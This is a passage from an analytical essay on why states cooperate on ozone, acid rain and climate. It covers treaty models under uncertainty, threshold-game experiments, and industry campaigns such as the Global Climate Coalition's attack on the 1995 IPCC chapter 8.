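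Poorer countries also received more time. According to a table from the UK Parliament, they had until 2010 to phase out CFCs and halons, which was 14 years longer than developed countries had for CFCs and 16 years longer for halons. A long delay helps a country much as a payment would, since substitutes tend to become cheaper and better in the meantime.

Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, summarises Barrett's 2001 argument that a treaty can be much larger than one among similar countries if the countries with most to gain commit first and then pay the others to join. According to Fujita, Barrett considered this consistent with the history of the Montreal Protocol. The membership fits his argument, since more than 100 countries had ratified within six years of the start of talks. But the treaty also stopped members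 from trading the chemicals with outsiders, so a developing country that stayed out risked losing its supplies. The fund was probably necessary to persuade large producers such as India and China to join, but their decision alone doesn't show how much the money influenced them and how much the threat to their trade did.

### Pushers and draggers

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, tested whether a country's ecological vulnerability and its cost of reducing emissions could predict what its government asks for in several pollution treaties. They expected vulnerable countries with low costs to be "pushers" for strict rules, and less vulnerable countries with high costs to be "draggers". They called countries "intermediates" when both vulnerability and costs were high, and "bystanders" when both were low.

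For ozone, the researchers used skin cancer rates to measure vulnerability. They had no rates from the mid-1970s for Austria or the Netherlands, and too few countries to separate ozone from the other causes of skin cancer. They chose to rely on what governments knew in the early 1980s, before it was clear that ozone thinned most near the poles. For acid rain, they used maps of how much acid each country's soils and lakes could absorb without damage. The maps dated from 1991, although governments had taken their positions by 1985. The researchers justified this by saying that earlier cuts had not greatly improved the ecosystems. They expressed costs as a share of national income.

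Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) later reviewed the results in *National Self-interest* and reported that most countries had behaved as predicted on ozone. On acid rain, only the pushers had done so, and most other countries did little about sulphur whatever their category.

Even on ozone, the scheme fitted two important countries badly. It classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the talks. One reason may be that the scheme ranks countries against each other, and the United States could face higher costs than most countries and still expect, as the EPA did, to gain more than sixty times what it spent. Costs also changed. In 1990 West Germany announced an early end to CFCs, after its government had concluded that alternatives were nearly ready for almost every use.

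Acid rain is the clearest case of a government responding to evidence about its own territory. West Germany changed its policy in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their forests were damaged. The harm had been thought to fall mainly on Scandinavian lakes, and the discovery gave West Germany, a large polluter, its own reason to cut emissions. Electoral competition may also have contributed, since the Green Party entered the federal parliament in 1983.

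Damage to German forests gave Britain much less reason to act than it gave Germany. In 1985 the Department of the Environment was willing to sign the Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30 per cent cut in sulphur, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Britain also objected to measuring cuts from 1980, because it had already made large cuts in the 1970s and would easily have met a target measured from 1970. Finland, which suffered from pollution from neighbouring parts of Russia, was willing to make a side payment for controls there.

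### Do exposed countries ask for more on climate?

Evidence about vulnerability has been a weaker predictor of climate policy. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe a 1995 test by Ian Rowlands, who scored 24 countries on their exposure to rising seas and farm losses and on the cost of changing their energy supply, then predicted whether each would be a pusher, an intermediate or a dragger. He was right about 11, only a little better than the eight or so expected from random guessing.

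Schuster's (2018) undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement*, found that the same two factors correctly predicted a country's position about a third of the time and roughly two thirds of the time. Schuster also cites two published studies in which vulnerability poorly predicted what countries did about their emissions. Interviews in five industrialised countries in the 1990s suggest one reason. Experts in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan said individual political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the evidence on harm or cost.

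A small emitter's own cuts hardly affect its climate, so a vulnerable country that emits little can be expected to demand a great deal from others while offering little itself, unless it hopes to set an example. Researchers will therefore find that vulnerability hardly matters if they measure a country's position by its own pledge, but they may find that it does matter if they look at what the country demands of others.

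Better evidence of national damage should change the emissions policy of large countries most, because they produce enough greenhouse gas for their own cuts to reduce the damage noticeably. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expected China, for example, to favour limits much more strongly if it came to see its low-lying coasts as threatened.

Countries that face serious damage from warming have disagreed in recent negotiations about what to ask for. Small island states and India, for example, took opposite sides in the 2026 dispute over the IPCC's timetable. India can expect heavy losses from warming and still prefer slower cuts to fast, expensive ones, particularly if other countries do not pay for them.

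### Agreeing before anyone knows who loses

If evidence about unequal harm can break up a deal, governments might do better to negotiate before they have that evidence. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this kind of ignorance the "veil of uncertainty". People who do not know how a rule will affect them have more reason to choose one that is good for everybody.

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, applied the idea to three countries with the same costs of cutting pollution but different benefits. Fujita writes each country's payoff as its benefit per unit of cuts, times everyone's total cuts, minus a cost equal to half the square of its own cuts. A country acting alone cuts until the last unit costs as much as the country gains from it. Countries in an agreement also count the gains to the other members, so they cut more.

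Suppose the three benefits are 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which country will have which. Each expects 2. After scientists discover the answer, the payoffs change:

| Country | No agreement | All three agree | It leaves, the other two stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each, before the finding | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Benefit 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Benefit 2 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Benefit 3 | 13.5 | 36 | 22.5 |

Before the finding, all three countries can agree. Afterwards the least affected country leaves, because it would get nothing from an agreement that requires costly cuts. The other two also separate, because the country with benefit 2 would get 9.5 in a pair and 10 with no agreement. The three end with a total of 29 instead of 54. Na and Shin concluded that countries should negotiate early and that better science could even make society worse off.

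The agreement countries reach when nobody knows who will lose is fragile, however. Each country's payoff is 18 whether it stays or leaves, and it signs only because economists assume that an indifferent country joins. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) also extends the model to more countries. With four or more, only three sign even when nobody knows who will lose. When they do know, the two with the most to gain sign. Among nearly 200 countries, a treaty with three members is hardly better than one with two.

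Side payments weaken Na and Shin's conclusion further. If the country with benefit 3 pays 11.5 to the one with benefit 1 and 1 to the other, all three countries get 1 more by staying than by leaving. This makes the agreement firmer than the one made in ignorance, which left no margin. Finus and Pintassilgo found that with ten or more countries and well-designed payments, knowing who will lose produces a better total result than not knowing. A country that suffers heavily has more to offer, and the members can share the extra gain.

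Fujita also concluded that timing makes no significant difference once countries can pay each other. His agreement among any number of countries depends on a severe rule that if one member deserts, the rest must go back to the cuts each would make alone. This would harm them too, so a deserter might not believe the threat. If the remaining members kept cooperating instead, a full agreement among four or more countries would fail even before anyone learned who would lose.

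The effect of better information also depends on what is uncertain. Na and Shin assumed that governments knew the total harm but not how it was divided. Finus and Pintassilgo considered the reverse, in which every country suffers equally but nobody knows how much. Better information then doesn't damage the agreement, and countries gain by matching their cuts to the true harm. They also considered countries that join first and decide how much to cut after learning more, much as governments do under a framework convention. When the division of harm is unknown and countries can't make side payments, this works better than learning before joining, because more countries join.

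The hardest assumption to defend is that every government starts with the same expectations. Saudi Arabia knew it sold oil, and small island states knew their land was low-lying. The Indian diplomat thought he knew whose problem ozone loss was before scientists had measured any outside Antarctica. Uncertainty about regional changes did not obviously help the climate talks either, and Bolin saw it as an obstacle. Nearly every government joined the 1992 climate convention while regional effects were still unclear, as Na and Shin would predict, but the convention required little of them.

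When governments tightened the ozone treaty in 1990, they had some idea of who would bear the harm. According to the previous year's synthesis, the tropics would probably lose much less ozone than the high latitudes. Governments agreed on a full phase-out and created the Multilateral Fund at the same meeting.

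## Does greater certainty make cooperation easier?

Governments can be unsure how bad a harm will be, how much pollution will cause it, or who will suffer most. These kinds of uncertainty affect cooperation differently. Economists and biologists have studied them by paying volunteers to play games about an approaching disaster, and by modelling treaties whose members learn more over time.

### Paying to avoid a loss

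In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. Players knew this probability from the start.

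A fair share of the fund was €20. At a 90 per cent risk, a player who paid it kept €20, while a player in a group that paid nothing could expect €4 on average. At 50 per cent both choices were worth €20, and at 10 per cent paying nothing was worth €36. Groups had a clear reason to fill the fund only at the highest risk, which was also the only level at which they often did.

Even then, about half of the groups failed to reach the target. The players knew the target and the odds exactly, but a player who doubted that the others would pay had good reason to keep the money.

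### When players know where the threshold is

In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups of ten players could buy chips to prevent a catastrophe. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, much as a cut in emissions slows gradual warming for everybody. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players could propose a group target and pledge a number of chips, but neither was binding.

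Without the €15 loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and returns only 5 to her, although it returns 50 to the group. The loss makes it an assurance game, in which each player prefers to contribute if the others do. If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can complete the 150 by spending €6, which saves her €15. If the others buy nothing, even her full 20 chips cannot prevent the catastrophe, so she should buy none. Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached it.

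Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce cooperation, because the same 150 chips would prevent the loss whatever its size. Uncertainty about the threshold, the number of chips needed to prevent the loss, reduced cooperation far more. When the computer drew the threshold at random from between 100 and 200, the groups bought an average of 77 chips. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the catastrophe, and the other had a 93 per cent chance of it.

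The average threshold was still 150, but no player's chips were now decisive. Within the range of possible thresholds, each additional chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the usual 5-cent return, while an expensive chip cost €1. The ten players together gained €2 from each additional chip, so each wanted the others to buy, and the game was again a prisoner's dilemma.

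### How narrow must the range be?

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added three narrower ranges, which brought the total to 500 students. In its model, one more chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer when the range is *R* chips wide. This equals the €1 price when *R* is about 15.8, so the model predicts that players will cooperate when the range is narrower and give up when it is wider.

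| Threshold lies between | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Average number of chips bought | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05, if it completes the 150 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 77 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups bought enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold fell, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of having bought enough. When the range widened to 140 to 160, no group bought even 140 chips. As uncertainty grew, the players' average proposal for the group rose from 152 chips to 166, but their purchases halved.

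The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe cost each player €30 instead of €15, the line in the model would be at about 31.6 chips, and the ranges of 20 and 30 chips would fall on the cooperative side. A finding that a catastrophe would be worse than expected could therefore offset uncertainty about where it begins. The experiment did not test this, because the loss was €15 throughout.

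### Warnings that arrive during the game

Other researchers have broadly confirmed that uncertain thresholds hurt cooperation. In an experiment by Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups did worst when they did not even know how likely each possible threshold was. However, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies have found no significant difference between known and unknown odds.

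Barrett and Dannenberg's players faced the same uncertainty throughout, whereas governments hope that scientists will reduce it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of reducing it with 240 people at an Australian university, who played ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups knew that they needed $120 to reach the threshold. The rest knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, or between $108 and $132.

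The wide warning made no reliable difference. After the narrow warning, average contributions were $124, against $101 in groups that received no warning. Seven of the ten groups paid at least $120, compared with three of ten without a warning, though with so few groups the difference could be due to chance. Only two of the groups given the narrow warning paid the $132 ($22 per person) that would have made them safe. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold, so a vague danger may still be better for cooperation than none.

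In these experiments the information was free. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) let players pay to learn the threshold, and success rose by 12 percentage points. It rose by another 11 when players could see whether their partner had bought the information, presumably because each could then expect the other to use it. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which cheap information helped groups reach the threshold but expensive information made them fail more often. Sharing the information with the whole group allowed cooperation to take hold at lower levels of risk. This is an argument for public scientific assessments, though the simulated players followed simple fixed rules.

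People sometimes choose information that hurts the group. In *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*, Innocenti and Rohde let a large sample of the German population choose between two biased sources of information about the value of a shared project. Whatever they had believed beforehand, most people chose the source more likely to report a low value, and contributions fell.

### What can students show about states?

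Unlike history, a laboratory experiment can isolate one cause. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had the same rules and the same average threshold, so the only likely reasons for the difference between 154 chips and 117 are chance and the width of the range of possible thresholds. The result also matched a prediction Barrett and Dannenberg had derived beforehand. It is good evidence that people recognise when their own contribution matters and act accordingly.

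These numbers do not carry over to treaties. Converting 15.8 chips into parts per million of carbon dioxide would require knowing what a catastrophe would cost each country and how much it would cost to prevent. The players were also equals who faced an immediate loss of €15 and could neither pay nor punish each other. Governments differ widely in what they stand to lose, and much of the loss would fall on people who cannot yet vote.

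Ministers also act for others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to contribute for them. Voters favoured selfish representatives, who held back and left the fairer ones to make up most of the shortfall. This setup is closer to a climate conference, but the voters were still a handful of people in a laboratory who could see what their representative did.

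### When learning shrinks a treaty

Treaty models give less reason to expect better information to help. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, added uncertainty and learning to the standard model of a treaty that nobody can enforce. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, concluded that learning about damage, whether complete or partial, generally lowers the total welfare a treaty can achieve.

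Suppose there are 20 identical countries. Restraint by one country costs it 4, as in the earlier examples, and is worth *b* to each of the 20. Members of a treaty restrain themselves only if one country's restraint is worth more than 4 to the members combined. If *b* is 1.2, one country's restraint is worth only 3.6 to three members, so a treaty of three changes nothing. It is worth 4.8 to four members, so they restrain themselves. None of the four will leave, because the other three would then stop restraining themselves. A fifth country will not join, because it gets 4.8 from the others' restraint by staying out and would get only 2 as a member.

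When the harm is worse, restraint is worthwhile with fewer members, so the treaty is smaller. If *b* is 1.8, three countries are enough and the rest stay out. If *b* is 0.6, the treaty needs seven. Suppose these two values are equally likely, so the average is 1.2.

| When countries learn *b* | Members | Total gain to all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 80 |
| Before joining, and it is 0.6 | 7 | 56 |
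| Before joining, and it is 1.8 | 3 | 96 |
| After joining, but before deciding on restraint | 3 | 48 on average |

Learning before joining gives an average gain of 76, less than the 80 that countries get without learning, because many countries join when restraint is worth little but few join when it is worth most. Learning after joining gives an even smaller gain, because three countries join and then do nothing if the news is good. All these gains are far below the 400 that the 20 countries could expect if they all restrained themselves, so free-riding does much more harm than learning.

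In *International environmental agreements with a stock pollutant, uncertainty and learning*, Ulph found that the effect of learning also depends on the membership rules. If countries may join or leave in each period, learning increases later membership but lowers total welfare. If they commit permanently, learning does no harm unless both the expected damage and the uncertainty about it are high.

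These results depend on restraint being all or nothing. When countries can adjust their cuts, learning the size of a shared harm does no damage. Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements*, regard the conditions that make ignorance better as the exception. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, reached much more favourable conclusions about learning with a more detailed climate model, in which unequal regions could pay each other.

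All this assumes that governments can assign probabilities to uncertain outcomes. *Uncertainty and International Climate Change Negotiations* instead assumes that they cannot, and that each chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Uncertainty itself can then stop them from coordinating, so better knowledge should help.

### Ozone and climate

Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol accepted deep cuts without an agreed threshold. This need not contradict the experiments, because uncertainty about a threshold prevents cooperation only when countries' reason for restraint is to avoid crossing it. By the EPA's estimate, the United States gained from the cuts whatever other countries did. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, which Barrett and Dannenberg cite as the kind of enforcement countries need when fear of a threshold is too weak to restrain them.

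The treaty models fit the ozone record less well. They imply that a treaty should have fewer members when scientists find that a problem is more serious, but after 1988 the evidence on ozone loss got worse while the limits became stricter and more countries joined. The models do not let members restrict trade or pay others to join, both of which the ozone treaty allowed.

The climate record is closer to the experiments, because the IPCC became more certain of the cause of warming without establishing exactly where catastrophe would begin. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets might tip at any carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million, and the world has passed the lower figure. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists did not identify 2°C as a threshold either. Governments agreed on it in 2009 and were discussing 1.5°C a year later.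 Under the Paris Agreement they have pledged less than their shared goal requires, much as players did when they did not know where the threshold was.

This fit is not proof, since high costs and the American Senate also explain weak climate treaties. A more precise estimate of the threshold is also unlikely to help. According to Climate Central, Barrett said that uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero to transform the talks, and that it could never fall that far. A precise warning may also come too late. Scientists could estimate how much chlorine opened the ozone hole only because the hole had already opened. Governments could still use that estimate in 1990 because the ozone layer can recover within decades, whereas a collapsed ice sheet could not.

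## How much did organised doubt blunt the evidence?

Some of the uncertainty that governments faced came from companies and think tanks that had reason to prolong it. They used much the same methods on ozone, nuclear winter and climate. They stressed what scientists did not yet know, promoted experts who disagreed, attacked individual researchers and demanded proof before anyone acted.

Such a campaign can succeed without convincing anyone that a danger is false. In the earlier example, a state gained from acting alone once *b*, its benefit from its own restraint, passed 4. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.5 chance of serious harm, a 0.75 chance that the pollution is responsible, and a loss of 12, so that *b* is 0.5 × 0.75 × 12 = 4.5. If a campaign lowers an official's estimate of the chance that the pollution is responsible to 0.6, *b* falls to 3.6 and the state is back in a prisoner's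 dilemma, even though the official still thinks the pollution is probably to blame.

Demanding proof goes further. At 4.5, restraint has only a 0.375 chance of preventing the harm, so the state will probably pay 4 for nothing. Paying is still worthwhile because the possible loss is so large, but an official who insists on proof treats the 0.375 as zero.

### How CFC makers bought time

In the 1970s, the aerosol industry ran one of the first such campaigns. According to the notes to The Parrot and the Igloo, David Lipsky's history of climate denial, a public-relations man named Makovsky said its real purpose was to give manufacturers time to find another propellant. Without the campaign, he said, "the ban would have come a lot sooner". He was describing his own trade's success, so he may have exaggerated.

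In 1980 the EPA considered limiting all uses of CFCs, and companies that made or used them formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the limits. The agency dropped the plan after Reagan took office, though his first officials disliked regulation and might have dropped it even without the Alliance. In 1976 manufacturers put 470,000 tons of CFCs into aerosols and 350,000 into other products. By 1985 the amount in aerosols had halved, but the amount in other products had grown to 540,000 tons, so the total was only about 5 per cent lower. Rowland, who had helped to raise the alarm in 1974, expected the industry to keep asking for more research, a tactic he called "studying the problem to death".

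The manufacturers did pay for real research, including the British team's Antarctic work after its government funding stopped. The results could go against them, a risk they would not have run with a pure publicity campaign.

By November 1986 the Alliance had changed its argument. Its chairman, Richard Barnett, wrote in the *New York Times* that the industry supported international action but would resist "premature, unilateral action" by American officials. He valued the equipment that relied on CFCs at more than $128 billion. DuPont's representatives still told Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis and that the science was inconclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The company reversed its position in March 1988.

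A second wave of attacks on ozone science came after governments had signed and tightened the treaty. Dixy Lee Ray, a former governor of Washington State, argued that volcanoes release far more chlorine than CFCs do, and the radio host Rush Limbaugh repeated this to a large audience. But volcanoes emit chlorine in a compound that, unlike CFCs, dissolves in water, so rain removes most of it before it reaches the stratosphere.

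In 1995 Republicans in the House of Representatives questioned the science of ozone depletion at a hearing. Two of them, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, introduced bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out of CFCs, but both bills failed. Rowland, Molina and Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry three weeks after the hearing, and the phase-out went ahead in January 1996. By then the chemical companies had invested in substitutes and would have lost money if Congress had brought CFCs back.

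### The Marshall Institute and the sceptics who were partly right

Three physicists, Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz, founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend Reagan's missile shield. Nuclear winter was a problem for their case. Sagan had put the threshold for it at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and the Soviet Union had roughly 9,000 strategic ones. A shield that stopped nine out of ten would still let about 900 through, which is within Sagan's range.

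The institute's motives were plain, but some of the criticism of nuclear winter was correct. Thompson and Schneider, who had no stake in missile defence, published the best revision in 1986 and found a milder cooling. In January 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could disrupt farming in South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, a regular critic of environmental warnings, replied on television that the smoke would stay low and rain out within days. Singer was much closer to the truth, but oil wells burn differently from cities, and the fires did not test the effects of a firestorm.

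A critic's sponsorship is a reason to check his claim, but it can't settle whether the claim is true. A government that had dismissed every critic because of who supported him would have kept an exaggerated estimate, while one that had accepted the critics' whole case would have missed the danger to harvests, which Thompson and Schneider still thought serious.

After the Cold War the Marshall Institute turned to the environment. In 1989 its founders published a report that attributed much of the century's warming to the sun, and presented it to White House officials. Seitz later became the best-known critic of the IPCC.

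### The Global Climate Coalition

In June 1989 the US National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition, partly to avoid mandatory cuts in carbon dioxide like those that chemical firms had just accepted for CFCs under the ozone treaty. The sociologist Brulle (2022) wrote the fullest history of the coalition, *Advocating inaction*, using its tax returns, testimony and press coverage. The coalition grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. Electricity, coal, steel and rail companies and their associations made up almost half of its members on average, and the American Petroleum Institute represented the large oil companies from the start.

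By 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments, which it repeated for a decade: the science was uncertain, cutting emissions would hurt the economy, and developing countries would have to take part. In 1992, the day before the IPCC presented an update, the coalition held a press conference at which Singer and another critic, Patrick Michaels, said there was "essentially no scientific evidence for global warming".

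The coalition cost little to run. Companies paid dues of 2,500 to 10,000 dollars in 1994, and it reported spending 8.3 million dollars in all. In 1993 it hired E. Bruce Harrison, who had developed the chemical industry's attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides. In 1995 Harrison's firm planned to recruit business leaders in chosen congressional districts, place opinion articles and find an outside economist to put the coalition's case to the press. Brulle found no proof that the coalition paid scientists to dissent, though a funding application from Singer survives.

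### The attack on chapter 8

The IPCC's sentence about a "discernible human influence" rested on chapter 8 of its 1995 report, whose lead author was Benjamin Santer of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. The printed report appeared in May 1996, two months before the Geneva climate conference. The coalition compared it with the draft delegates had seen in Madrid and found that Santer had changed the text afterwards.

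The Global Climate Coalition's *The IPCC* (1996), a nine-page paper, accused the panel of "cleansing" a chapter of its 1995 report for political purposes. Ben Santer, the chapter's lead author, had removed a concluding summary that said no study to date had "positively attributed all or part" of the observed climate change to human causes. He had also cut the answer "We do not know" to the question of when scientists would identify a human effect.

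Santer (1996) reported that *Energy Daily* based an article on the paper on 22 May, and the *Washington Times* based an editorial on it two days later. According to *Hot Politics*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the critics, the coalition also sent a memorandum to Congress and the White House. On 12 June, Seitz (1996) repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal* in *A Major Deception on Global Warming*, writing that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. He had not been in Madrid or contacted Santer.

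Santer and 40 colleagues replied that they had changed the chapter because reviewers and governments had asked them to. The American government's review had said it was essential that the authors modify their text after the Madrid discussions. About a fifth of the published chapter still dealt with uncertainties. Its main conclusion, that the results "point towards a human influence on climate", was the same as in the October draft. No other chapter had a summary at the end like the one that was removed.

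The coalition called the rewriting secret, but admitted in the same paper that the chairman, John Houghton, had announced in Madrid that the authors would bring the chapters into line with the summary for policymakers. It objected that he made the announcement after midnight, when most delegates had left and the rest wanted to go before the doors closed. That is a fair complaint about how the meeting ended, but the governments had nearly six months to object before the attack became public, and none of the 96 represented in Madrid ever supported the charge.

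Edwards and Schneider (1997) found in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after a meeting had accepted it. They called the coalition's reading "not completely implausible" and urged the panel to tighten its procedures. Schneider had worked on the text in Madrid and signed Santer's reply, so he had good reason to say that the rules were clear. *Nature* rejected the accusation as politically motivated and generally false, but thought that the changes might have shifted the chapter subtly towards the report's conclusions. Both concessions concern wording and procedure, and do not support the charge of fraud.

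The defence reached fewer people than the attack. UCAR, a consortium of universities that study the atmosphere, reprinted both replies in *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), with the *Wall Street Journal*'s cuts marked. The newspaper had left out the names of Santer's 40 co-signatories and cut more than half of a letter from the IPCC's leaders, including their account of how review worked, which was the point in dispute. Santer told Edwards and Schneider that answering the charges took up most of his summer and kept him from his research.

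### What the companies' own scientists told them

In December 1995 the coalition's own technical advisers gave it a paper written mainly by a Mobil scientist. They said that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect and the potential for human emissions to affect climate are "well established and cannot be denied". They also found the dissenters' theories unconvincing. The *New York Times* reported in 2009 that the coalition's managers approved the paper only after asking for the section on the dissenters to be removed.

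Exxon's scientists began projecting global warming in the late 1970s. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared these projections in *Science* with the temperatures later recorded. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 per cent were accurate. The projected warming averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C a decade. The researchers also scored each projection's skill on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. Exxon's projections averaged 72, and the forecasts that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66.

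Exxon expressed far more doubt in public than its own researchers' findings supported. In October 1997 its chairman, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. ExxonMobil has denied that it misled anyone. The accuracy of its scientists' forecasts does not prove that executives believed them at the time, and the scientists published some of this work openly.

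In April 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, with members from Exxon, Chevron and the Marshall Institute, drafted a plan to change public opinion. They wrote that "victory" would come when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. They proposed to recruit and train five scientists without a long record in the debate, presumably because the familiar ones had lost credibility. The plan leaked to the *New York Times* within weeks, and nobody has established how much of it the group carried out.

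### What can anyone show about the effect?

Harrison's clients wanted to influence voters, legislators and negotiators, and the evidence differs for each.

Experiments show that organised doubt can sway the public, at least briefly. In a 2017 study of more than 2,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. These participants raised their estimate of the agreement by about 20 percentage points, but the gain vanished among others who also saw a petition, promoted by Seitz in 1998, claiming that thousands of scientists dissented. Warning people beforehand that some groups use such tactics preserved between a third and two thirds of the gain. The study measured beliefs about scientists minutes after the message, so it is weak evidence of how doubt affects votes.

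Surveys from the time of Kyoto only loosely support the idea that organised doubt blunted the evidence. Jon Krosnick and colleagues questioned Americans before and after the national debate of autumn 1997, when industry groups were running a $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty. Overall belief in global warming hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved further apart. The Clinton administration was campaigning too, so the surveys cannot isolate the effect of the advertisements. William O'Keefe, who ran the industry coalition, called the campaign very successful.

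The coalition had more access to legislators. According to O'Keefe, it met members of Congress every week in 1997 and helped senators Byrd and Hagel gather support for their resolution. But its advertisements began only in September, after the Senate had voted 95–0 for the resolution in July. When the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign after Kyoto, its members saw no need for one, because the resolution and the Republican majority already blocked ratification.

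The best estimate of lobbying's effect on a climate law comes from a later case, the bill to cap American emissions that passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to work out which firms expected to gain or lose from the bill, and concluded that lobbying on both sides had cut its chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent. That is a large effect, but even without lobbying the bill would have had close to an even chance. The estimate also covers all lobbying, most of it presumably about cost, so it does not separately measure the effect of doubt about the science.

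The coalition's influence on international texts looks smaller. Schneider recalled that Saudi delegates in Madrid often objected soon after receiving notes from the coalition's representative, but Saudi Arabia sold oil and had its own reasons to object. The Saudis then sent nobody to the group that redrafted the disputed passage. A Kenyan delegate who had wanted to drop the whole chapter did attend, and after several hours with its authors he told the meeting he had no objections left. The key sentence survived with weaker wording.

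The coalition sent 25 people to Berlin in 1995 to prevent mandatory limits, and regarded the resulting mandate as a disaster. The United States endorsed binding targets in 1996, five weeks after Seitz's article. Brulle quotes an IPCC official who called the attack on Santer "totally ineffective". But Brulle goes too far when he writes that the Geneva conference fully endorsed the IPCC's report. Raghavan reported at the time that members of OPEC and others blocked a full endorsement.

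Raymond also tried to influence the talks with his speech in Beijing, where he urged developing countries to resist limits, while at home his industry argued that no treaty would be fair unless it limited those countries too. But they had won their exemption in Berlin two and a half years earlier, so at most he can have strengthened their refusal to accept limits.

The coalition regularly told the National Association of Manufacturers that it had succeeded. Its four main claims to success all have other explanations.

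| Outcome | What the coalition did | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 convention without binding limits | Lobbied at the talks and in Rio | The first President Bush refused to sign binding limits |
| Voluntary American climate plan, 1993 | Testified to Congress four times, hired Harrison | Congress had just rejected Clinton's energy tax |
| Senate resolution, July 1997 | Met members weekly, helped its sponsors | Real objections to cost and to the exemption |
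| Rejection of Kyoto, March 2001 | Gave its views to the new administration | George W. Bush had opposed the treaty as a candidate |

The strongest single document on the last of these is a set of talking points that State Department staff prepared for a June 2001 meeting between the coalition and Paula Dobriansky, who led American climate negotiations. One read "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you", according to Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting*. (Brulle says the meeting was with White House staff.) The officials who wrote this did not intend to publish it, which makes it more credible. But they meant Dobriansky to say it to guests whose support she wanted, so it may have been flattery. They were also writing three months after the decision, which their department had not made.

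In April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Doubtful on Timely Option to Climate Pact*, the State Department had opposed Kyoto on the Senate's two grounds, cost and the exemption. These were also two of the coalition's three arguments. The same notes for Dobriansky are better evidence of the coalition's access than of its influence on Kyoto. She was to ask what kind of international alternative its members would support. Exxon and the coal industry's Climate Council received similar invitations that year. Her staff called the Council "one of the most ardent opponents" of the protocol in Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Don Pearlman, Climate Council Meeting*.

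### Would costs and party politics have been enough?

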